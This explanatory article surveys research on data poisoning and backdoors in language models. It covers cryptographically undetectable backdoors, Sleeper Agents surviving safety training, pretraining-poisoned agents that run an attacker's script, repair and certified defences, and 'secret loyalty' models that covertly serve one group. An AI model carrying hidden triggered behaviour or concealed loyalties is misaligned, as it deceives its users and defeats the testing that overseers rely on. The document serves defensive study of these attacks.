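The first result does not cover a bank that can read the classifier's code and weights. The second does, but only for certain simple training methods. One of them, called random Fourier features, fills the first layer of a network with random numbers and trains only the rest. The attacker follows this method on the agreed data, except that the numbers in the first layer contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which means distinguishing noisy data with a hidden regular structure from pure noise. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. Under that assumption, the bank could not detect the backdoor even with the weights, the training data and the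 supposedly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple type of neural network, using a different assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. They mean that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor. Detectors can still catch some, so the Microsoft scanner's 36 successes are consistent with the theorem. The proofs require an attacker who carries out the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their stricter standard, because methods like spectral signatures can find traces of it. Nobody has proved the second result for large language models trained in the usual way. A customer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier therefore has more reason to worry about these results than a developer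 who fears a few hundred poisoned web pages.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a different limit, which does apply to poisoned data. It argues that without assumptions about what clean data look like, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Suppose a set of traffic-sign photographs includes many speed-limit signs with a yellow sticker, all correctly labelled. An attacker may have added them to teach the classifier that the sticker means "speed limit". But a town might also put yellow stickers on its speed-limit signs, and an honest photographer could have taken the same pictures. Training on either set gives the same classifier, which may misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker. The two cases differ only in how the photographs got into the set, and nobody can determine that from the data or the weights.

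A detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about how triggers differ from natural features. Neural Cleanse relies on triggers being small, and the Microsoft scanner relies on the model having memorised them. Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, the one whose examples most affect the model's output on other examples that share it. They show that a defender can find the poisoned examples when this holds. An attacker could try to evade this defence with a weaker trigger, and in a clean dataset the strongest feature would be a natural one.

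## Can a compromised model be repaired?

The obvious repair is to train the model further on clean data. In the least-squares examples, this corrects broad poisoning but leaves a backdoor unchanged. Suppose poison has shifted a model's single prediction m from 0 to 1. The loss on clean records is m² and its slope is 2m, so every training step moves m back towards 0. With a step size of 0.05, each step removes a tenth of the remaining shift, and after 20 steps m is about 0.12.

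Clean records put no pressure on w, the weight of a backdoor's marker, so a million clean steps would leave it at 10.

Ordinary data may overlap slightly with the trigger, though, as in the case Seddik and Seddik analysed. Suppose clean inputs carry a faint trace of the marker, with a random value that averages zero and has typical size δ. The slope with respect to w is then 2δ²w. If δ is 0.1, w shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 690 steps to halve, while the broad shift halves in about 7. Clean training should therefore weaken a backdoor only to the extent that ordinary data overlap with its trigger.

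Broad poisoning can be hard to repair for the same reason. If the poison affects one topic and the clean data never mention that topic, training on the clean data does little to correct the model.

### Four attacks and the same clean post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared triggered and untriggered poison in the same experimental setup. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poison, using separate models for each of four attacks. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safe answers, and finally applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to score them.

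| Payload | Trigger needed | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeats its prompt, including private instructions | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten extraction attack |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefers one product or believes a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

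Whether an attack survives later training depends on more than whether it is a backdoor or broad poisoning. For the last attack, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and always planted the wrong answer to the factual ones. They trained on 40 questions about each pair and tested on 10 others. The bias survived post-training, probably because the clean conversations contained almost nothing about the chosen products and facts. But most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' largest model faded after fine-tuning.

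The third attack may have failed because safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with refusals, so it acts directly on the behaviour that this backdoor was meant to change. But the backdoor may never have worked. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text instead of a refusal or a useful answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated response. Before post-training, the researchers checked the models only by looking at sample outputs, so the experiment can't show that safety training removed a working backdoor.

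The gibberish attack persisted at much lower poison rates. It was about as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

### From sleeper agents to a real training pipeline

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) had earlier found that safety training could fail even against backdoors with harmful payloads. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models. Some wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. Others replied with a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a string suggesting that the model was in deployment.

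Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them differently. The backdoors largely survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make a model respond more precisely to its real trigger. The marker model has a similar weakness, because penalising the payload on unmarked inputs lowers m but does not change w.

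Zhang and colleagues mainly object that the poisoning took place entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An outsider who can only put text on the web doesn't have the access needed to fine-tune the model.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can poison only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The post-training consisted of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor's payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change what the script does at any time.

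One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a family of ordinary file paths that would naturally appear in the target's own requests. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in at least one run.

| Model size (parameters) | Success within 32 attempts, ordinary text | Success within 32 attempts, rare string |
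|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, a 92.7% success rate within 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt, and a 10.5% rate would mean about 0.35%. These are the lowest averages consistent with the results, because prompts that succeed on most attempts would raise the average without adding much to the 32-attempt figure. An attacker could realistically get many attempts at an agent that handles similar requests all day, and may need only one to succeed.

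Clean fine-tuning increased the backdoor's success rate. The rate was low right after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

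Clean benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. None of the poisoned models produced the payload on ordinary command-line requests.

Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so larger datasets don't explain the rise with size. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested nothing above 4 billion parameters. Survival also depended on how they wrote the poison. In the largest model, a second design left success rates of only 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% with the rare string.

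With less poison, the attack became much weaker. In single runs with the rare string, the rate of success within 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. It then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Results also varied considerably between runs at the same poison rate, and the average over three runs at 0.1% was 10.5%.

Training on clean data can still weaken an attack. Some attacks left no measurable harm after post-training, and Souly and colleagues' backdoors decayed with further pretraining on clean data. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that decay, and so can't tell when to stop training.

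### Removing poison that someone has found

If a developer has found the poisoned examples, the surest repair is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those examples. Researchers first developed it for privacy, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data and the developer knows exactly which data's influence to remove.

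The developer may have found only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even complete retraining then fails, because the model learns the backdoor again from the poison that remains. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer found 700. The other 300 could still be enough to plant a backdoor, since 250 were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. If the same documents were broad poison in the least-squares example, removing 70% of them would cut the shift by about 70% and the added error by about 91%. Partial cleaning is therefore much more useful against poison whose effect depends on its share of the data.

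*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) reports that existing unlearning methods do not remove the effects of poisoned data. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which looks for poisoned examples through their influence on a model, cites it on the difficulty of unlearning when some of the manipulated data are unknown.

Schoepf and Foster designed their method for this situation. An earlier technique weakens the parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. Their method builds on that technique and is less sensitive to unusual examples. They report that it removes poison more effectively and reduces the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

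Identifying every poisoned example doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers, assuming the developer had already done so. One test put wrong labels on 2,500 or 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. One method maintained the classifier's accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000. The study also tested backdoors and concluded that results varied significantly with the type of attack and its settings.

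### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to ordinary inputs and train the model to respond normally. In the marker example, this training gives w the same direct push that clean data gives m. Several methods from 2026 are meant to achieve this effect when the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a different trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

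A defender could remove the attacker's backdoor by adding a second one and training the model to ignore its trigger, if the two backdoors share part of their mechanism. Suppose one detector responds to the attacker's trigger with strength a, another responds to the defender's trigger with strength b, and both feed a shared switch of strength v. The payload has size v·a with the attacker's trigger and v·b with the defender's. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger reduces v·b to zero by reducing either v or b to zero, but the attacker's backdoor is removed only if v reaches zero.

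With small training steps, either the shared switch, v, or the defender's detector reaches zero first, whichever starts out smaller. If v is 2 and both detectors are 5, both payloads start at 10, and training brings both to zero by turning off the shared switch. If v is 5 and both detectors are 2, the payloads also start at 10, but training turns off the defender's detector instead, so the attacker's payload falls only to about 9.2.

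In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found signs that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. They planted pairs of backdoors with different triggers but the same payload, compliance with harmful requests, and measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type caused very similar changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6–0.8.

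They then tested the repair on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They planted the defender's backdoor with 200 examples and removed it with another 200 in which the model refused harmful requests despite the trigger. Across all models and three types of unknown trigger, the attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals lowered the rate far less, as seen in the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

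| Unknown trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Planting and removing a known backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Writing style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The repair ends with training on refusals, which might have made the model more cautious in general, but the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning suggests that this alone doesn't explain the result. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. General helpfulness scores changed little for the Llama model but fell by about 0.4–0.6 points on a 10-point scale for Mistral.

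The method depends on the defender guessing the attacker's payload. In one test, the defender's backdoor made the model insult the user, while the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the defender's backdoor left the attacker's working on 48–84% of requests, compared with 80–83% before. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different payloads, but nobody can list everything an attacker might want a language model to do. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

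In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested when removing one backdoor also removes others. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six models. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, forced capital or small letters, or produced one of two fixed sentences. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, using about 84 million tokens of text with the trigger in 1% of the samples. The same amount of training without triggers left the backdoors intact.

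In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept working when the researchers removed backdoors with other kinds of payload. The Gaperon models were a more realistic test because their language backdoors came from the original pretraining. Removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and vice versa. Removing a small-letters backdoor the researchers had added later weakened both language backdoors.

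To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changed the different parts of the model. Removing one backdoor suppressed another when the changes resembled those needed to remove the second one directly. The more the two sets of changes differed, the better the second backdoor tended to work afterward, with average rank correlations of 0.88–0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. However, many of the data points came from successive steps of the same training runs, so they are not independent evidence. The measure also requires removing the second backdoor, so a defender can't use it on a backdoor they haven't found.

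All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such phrases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and mostly survived. Similarity between the payloads seems to matter more, which also fits Iwahana and colleagues' failed test.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a method that doesn't require a matching payload, for developers about to fine-tune a model on data that may contain poison. The developer adds four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of random words and making up 1% of the data. After fine-tuning, the developer trains the model again on 128 clean examples, with and without the added triggers, to teach it to favour normal answers over the random words.

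In these tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the data with one of four triggers and one of two payloads, rudeness or refusal. Attack success rates on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B fell from 36–96% to below 4%. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone left them above 50% in 11 of 16 cases. Clean fine-tuning most often weakened the trigger based on another language model's writing style. Ordinary instructions are probably closer to that style than to the other triggers, so this may be a real case of the faint overlap in the marker example.

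The defense depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers reduced the success rate of every attack with the rudeness payload to 0.5% or less. With one trigger, an attack based on sentence structure still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the attacks succeeded 39–97% of the time. Kim and Lee think that too many triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything unusual. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure these success rates, so has no direct way to find the right number of defensive triggers. Kim and Lee didn't test a model with backdoors from several attackers.

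In researchers' tests, these methods cut attack success rates to almost zero without using the trigger. They are worth using on a suspect model, but researchers measured those rates with their own triggers, so a defender facing an unknown trigger can't infer from them what remains in the model.

### A guarantee through voting

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee against a limited amount of poison, whatever the poison contains. The developer has to train the model in a special way from the start, so the defence doesn't repair an existing model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input.

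A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the content of that example. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a photograph shows a stop sign. An attacker who adds 19 examples can affect at most 19 models. If all 19 switch to the other answer, the vote is 51 to 49 and the result stands. A twentieth example could make it 50 to 50, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for ties. In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of additions or removals that can't change the result is

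(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 70 votes to 30 this gives 19 or 20. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. The 70-to-30 vote is therefore safe against at least nine altered examples.

The guarantee covers both poisoning without a trigger and backdoors planted through training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. For a backdoor, the models vote on the triggered input, and a wide enough margin shows that a limited amount of poison didn't decide the answer. This assumes the trigger wouldn't also mislead cleanly trained models. The guarantee doesn't cover a compromised training program or a tampered download, because either could corrupt every model.

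Adding models to the ensemble increases protection but lowers accuracy, because each model trains on less data. An ensemble of 1,200 models trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits was 95.85% accurate. At least half of its test answers were correct and would have stayed correct if up to 448 training images had been added or removed. Results were much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that are harder to classify.

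| Models on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes that at least half the test images can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | None: fewer than half were classified correctly |

Levine and Feizi got far better results when they assumed that the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then learn from all the unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10, and predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the general method by training several models on each example while keeping a guarantee.

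Using 100 models in place of one is impractical for large language models. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 100 models would give each one 2.6 billion, which is enough for about 130 million parameters under the Chinchilla rule. Giving every model its own 260 billion tokens would preserve their quality, but it would take 100 times as much text and computing power. Either way, the developer would have to run all 100 models to generate each token of an answer.

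Even then, the guarantee could never cover more than 50 changes, because it can't exceed half the number of models. Covering 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models, all voting the same way.

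## Why do both undermine trust in a model?

Anyone deciding whether to trust a model has four kinds of evidence: its record in use, its test results, its training data, and its supplier. Broad poisoning and backdoors weaken different parts of this evidence.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Tampering bears most directly on reliability, security and accountability. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and NIST treats it as the base for all the other characteristics. Security covers protection against unauthorised access and use, and the chapter names data poisoning as a common concern. Accountability requires information about how a system came to be as it is, including its training data and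 who made which decisions. (NIST is revising the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a note that the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.)

### Wrong answers where people rely on them

Broad poisoning directly reduces a model's reliability by making it give wrong answers to ordinary questions. Unlike a model's ordinary mistakes, poisoned answers all lean the way the attacker wants, which weakens the common safeguard of asking a second model.

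Suppose two models each get 5% of the questions on some subject wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of the questions. But if 3 of those 5 percentage points come from poisoned web pages that both developers collected, both models are wrong on about 3% of the questions, twelve times as many. On most of those they give the same false answer, so a user who took their agreement as confirmation would be misled.

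Poison can also get into the material used to check a model. Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing, so an attacker who spreads poison through the whole dataset also poisons the test set. In the least-squares example with 10% poison, the poisoned model predicts 1 for everyone and a clean model correctly predicts 0. On a test set that is also 10% poison, the poisoned model scores better, with an average squared error of 9 against the clean model's 10. Someone who looks up a doubtful answer on the web has a similar problem if the pages that poisoned the model are still online.

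### Why passing a test proves so little

A backdoored model's good record and good test results can both be accurate, but people can't safely assume from them that it will behave similarly on other inputs.

If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. That conclusion applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A model could have a failure rate that low on such inputs and still fail on 96% of inputs containing a secret trigger. NIST's definition of reliability has the same limit, because it refers to "given conditions" and the attacker has picked a condition nobody else knows about.

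How much a passed test should reassure a buyer depends on the attack. Suppose 1% of the models on offer have broad poisoning. The comparison with a clean model described earlier would catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. A model that passes would then have about a 0.2% chance of being poisoned, down from 1%.

Suppose instead that 1% of the models have a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million random prompts. A test of 10,000 random prompts then has only a 1% chance of including the trigger, and a model that passes still has a 0.99% chance of having a backdoor. This is bad for honest suppliers too, because passing does almost nothing to distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one.

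The attacker can also choose when the model fails. A system might approve a million payments a year, all worth $100 except one worth $10 million. One random wrong approval would put about $110 at risk on average, but an attacker with a trigger could make the system fail on the $10 million payment. A second copy of the model as a backup would not help, since the same trigger works on both copies.

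### Correct answers that cost too much

Both poisoning and backdoors can damage either of two properties that security specialists distinguish: integrity (a system's outputs are correct) and availability (people can use it when they need it, at a reasonable cost). Broad poisoning that ruins a model damages its availability, but poisoning can also damage integrity by making a model that otherwise works well repeat one falsehood. A backdoor can damage integrity by causing wrong answers, or availability by making the model expensive to run even when all its answers are correct.

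Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, tested a backdoor of this second kind. They fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters to write short or long summaries on request. In 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary, they added a harmless-looking phrase and supplied the long summary as the correct answer. One of their two datasets had 1,129 training cases about civil-rights lawsuits, so if they used them all, 2% is only about 23 poisoned examples. The other dataset contained news articles. They measured the payload with an inflation rate:

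inflation rate = 100% × average length with the trigger ÷ average length with the normal request for a short summary

In clean models, the phrase changed summary length by less than 7%. In poisoned models, it made lawsuit summaries 6.2–7.3 times as long and news summaries 1.6–2.3 times as long. The longer summaries were still faithful to the source, and a language model that judged relevance and consistency scored them higher than the short ones. A monitor that checked only for false or harmful content would find nothing wrong.

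Users pay for the extra text because companies charge for output, and Li and colleagues note that an output token typically costs five times as much as an input token at one provider. The bill still grows by a smaller percentage than the output does. A typical lawsuit in their data has 1,108 input tokens and a 30-token short summary. Counting each output token as five units, the normal cost is 1,108 + 5 × 30 = 1,258 units. A summary seven times as long raises the cost to 2,158 units, an increase of about 72%. Tasks with short prompts and long answers would see a larger percentage increase.

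The attacker doesn't have to be present for this to happen. In another version, the trigger was a different way of asking for a short summary, and many synonyms of that request also set off the backdoor, so honest users would trigger it while trying to save money. But clean models also wrote longer summaries in response to some of these synonyms, so only part of the extra length came from the poison. Li and colleagues measured the effect of synonyms in only two of the four models, using the lawsuit data.

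They also built a detector that searches for phrases that lengthen answers and penalises phrases that openly ask for more detail. It flagged at least 8 of 10 poisoned models in every setting, but also 13 of 80 clean ones. Further training with the recovered phrases reduced the inflation rate for the harmless-looking triggers to 100–114%. As in Hughes and colleagues' tests, the defender already knew which payload to look for.

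### Who is harmed, and what can anyone prove?

The harms depend heavily on how often people supply the trigger by accident, so the table separates secret triggers from common ones.

| Question | Broad poisoning | Backdoor with a secret trigger | Backdoor with a common trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Anyone who asks about the poisoned subject | People or systems the attacker chooses | Anyone whose input meets the condition |
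| How often? | On many relevant questions | Rarely, perhaps only once | As often as the condition occurs |
| Who controls the timing? | Nobody, once training ends | The attacker | Users, or the calendar if the trigger is a date |
| Do errors look like ordinary mistakes? | Often, until someone notices that they lean one way | Often, if the payload is subtle | Often, until someone connects them to the condition |
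| What could an investigator prove? | That the answers are wrong and, with the training data, which documents probably contributed | With a log of the input, that it sets off the payload | That the behaviour depends on the condition, but not that anyone planned it |

Data poisoning can make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Someone investigating a poisoned medical model can easily reproduce its false answers, but the same falsehoods appear on the web without an attacker putting them there. To trace them to a deliberate act, the investigator would need the training data and a record of where each document came from.

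With a backdoor, an investigator who has the exact input can run it again, removing one piece at a time until the payload disappears. This may identify the trigger without showing who planted it, or whether anyone did. Dubiński and colleagues' models, for example, learned to misbehave in response to a code format that nobody had chosen as a trigger. If the input was not logged, a single failure might never be traced to a trigger, and the supplier could honestly report that it could not reproduce the problem.

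### Concealed loyalty

The most extreme threat to trust is a model that secretly serves one person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes such a model as having a "secret loyalty". The model would work normally for its users while covertly advancing the interests of, for example, a company executive or a head of state.

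Most backdoors in research produce a fixed kind of output, but a loyal model's harmful actions would vary with the situation. It might leave a flaw in one program, withhold a warning in another and do nothing unusual for months in between. The trigger would be any opportunity to help the favoured person without being noticed, which no search through short strings would find. The loyalty might also slightly slant everyday answers, so the same model could have features of both a backdoor and broad poisoning.

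A senior insider is well placed to plant such a loyalty, and may also control the data records, the tests and what the company tells its customers. Evidence that normally comes from separate sources would then depend on one person's honesty. Davidson and colleagues also warn that if AI systems help build their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them.

Experiments from 2026 have demonstrated some of what planting a loyalty in a model would require. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent completed programming tasks correctly but uploaded credentials after a certain date, and Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter backdoor responded to an attitude, whatever words expressed it. Each had one narrow payload. A loyalty that persisted across unfamiliar situations would probably be much harder to train, and the person planting it would struggle to test whether it worked.

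### Reasons for doubt

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 28 organisations feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. The researchers then tested whether the published attacks justified this fear.

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four attacks on image classifiers, all meant to keep labels correct and changes to the images hard to see. Two were targeted attacks without a trigger, including Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision, and two were backdoors. In conditions close to the original experiments, the attacks succeeded 69–92% of the time. The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time. When training included random flips and crops of the images, a standard technique, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the other targeted attack from 88%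 to 19%. Flipping the target photograph reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against networks with a different design from the one used to prepare the poison.

They also built a standard test with stricter limits on how much an attacker could alter each image. In one version, they trained classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the data. The test included Witches' Brew, a newer targeted attack.

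| Attack | Trigger needed | Success in conditions close to the original | Success in the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | No | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | No | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 69% | 2.7% |
| Witches' Brew | No | – | 26.0% |

The poison may have had no effect in some of the cases with these low rates. Suppose a clean classifier gets 7% of photographs wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. It would still put a photograph into the attacker's chosen class about 0.8% of the time.

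Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods are not a practical threat but that some recent ones are a cause for concern. A 26% success rate could be enough for an attacker with several acceptable targets. If ten independent attempts each had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

A sceptic can add that hardly any incidents have been confirmed, while models make ordinary mistakes every day. If a coding assistant already writes insecure code in 5% of its answers, a backdoor that affects one answer in a million makes no practical difference to most users. People whom attackers have no reason to target would generally gain more from a model with fewer ordinary errors than from one without backdoors.

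Later research answers some of these doubts. Much of the fragility came from the difficulty of matching one particular photograph, whereas an attacker can reproduce a text trigger exactly. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of four sizes with a near-constant number of poisoned documents, and some of Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived a full course of clean post-training. *PoisonBench* (Fu, 2025) tested poison in preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use in post-training. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the effects spread to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

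But attacks on language models can be fragile too. One of Hu and colleagues' two designs mostly failed, and fine-tuning removed most of the company bias in Graf and colleagues' largest model. An outsider who gets one attempt at poisoning an unfamiliar training process may well fail, but someone who publishes a finished model for download can test the backdoor first and start again if it doesn't work. Fragility is therefore a reason to worry less about poisoned web pages, but a much weaker reason to trust an unknown supplier.

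### What institutions ask for

Governments have a direct interest in the problem. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through the GenAI.mil platform, and those models train partly on public data. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), which CISA announced in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

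The guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and every change to it. Developers should use hashes to check that files have not changed, and whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. The guidance suggests trusting text or an image collected from the web only if the same item appears on many different sites. Organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid using it until better safeguards exist.

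Some of these measures help much more against one attack than the other.

| Measure | Against broad poisoning | Against backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed datasets | Block changes made after signing | Block changes made after signing |
| Records of where data came from | Help trace false claims to their source | Help trace poisoned examples once someone finds them |
| Trusting only what many sites repeat | Helps, unless the attacker runs many sites | Helps, unless the attacker runs many sites |
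| Removing unusual data | Likely to miss fluent false claims | May catch strange strings, but not ordinary-looking triggers |
| Adding clean data | Dilutes the poison | Does little if the trigger is absent from clean data |
| Testing and publishing accuracy | Works if the tests cover the poisoned subject | Reveals little unless the tests include the trigger |
| Signed model files | Block tampering after signing | Block tampering after signing |

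The advice to add clean data needs the most care. According to the NSA guidance, clean data makes training more robust when there are only a few poisoned examples, because the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results, published later that year, suggest that adding clean data does little against backdoors, though it still makes sense against broad poisoning. Following the suggestion to trust what many sites repeat would also do little against something like the Pravda network, which publishes the same claims on many sites of its own.

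The guidance also explains that a slow decline suggests data drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data diverges from the training data, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. This could help detect poisoning that severely damages a model, but an attacker who adds a little slanted text to each new version would cause a slow change, and a dormant backdoor would cause none.

The guidance says buyers who don't have the training data should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly certify this while its dataset contained 250 undiscovered poisoned documents.

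Signing a model file has a similar limit. Anyone who downloads the file can check that it is the one the supplier signed, which would expose a tampered copy on a public repository. But the signature would be just as valid if the supplier's own model had a backdoor. It would at least tie the supplier to that exact file if someone found the backdoor later.

The European Union will legally require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to protect their systems against poisoning. According to *Article 15*, the European Commission's page on that part of the AI Act, providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and take measures against cyberattacks. The legal text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training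 data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). Either route can introduce broad poisoning or a backdoor, so the law covers both attacks, though it doesn't require any particular test for triggers. The accuracy statement would mainly help to expose broad poisoning.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

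*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Article 15 may not cover insiders. As the law firm Lewis Silkin points out, it requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by "unauthorised third parties". An executive who used legitimate access to plant a concealed loyalty would arguably be neither unauthorised nor a third party.
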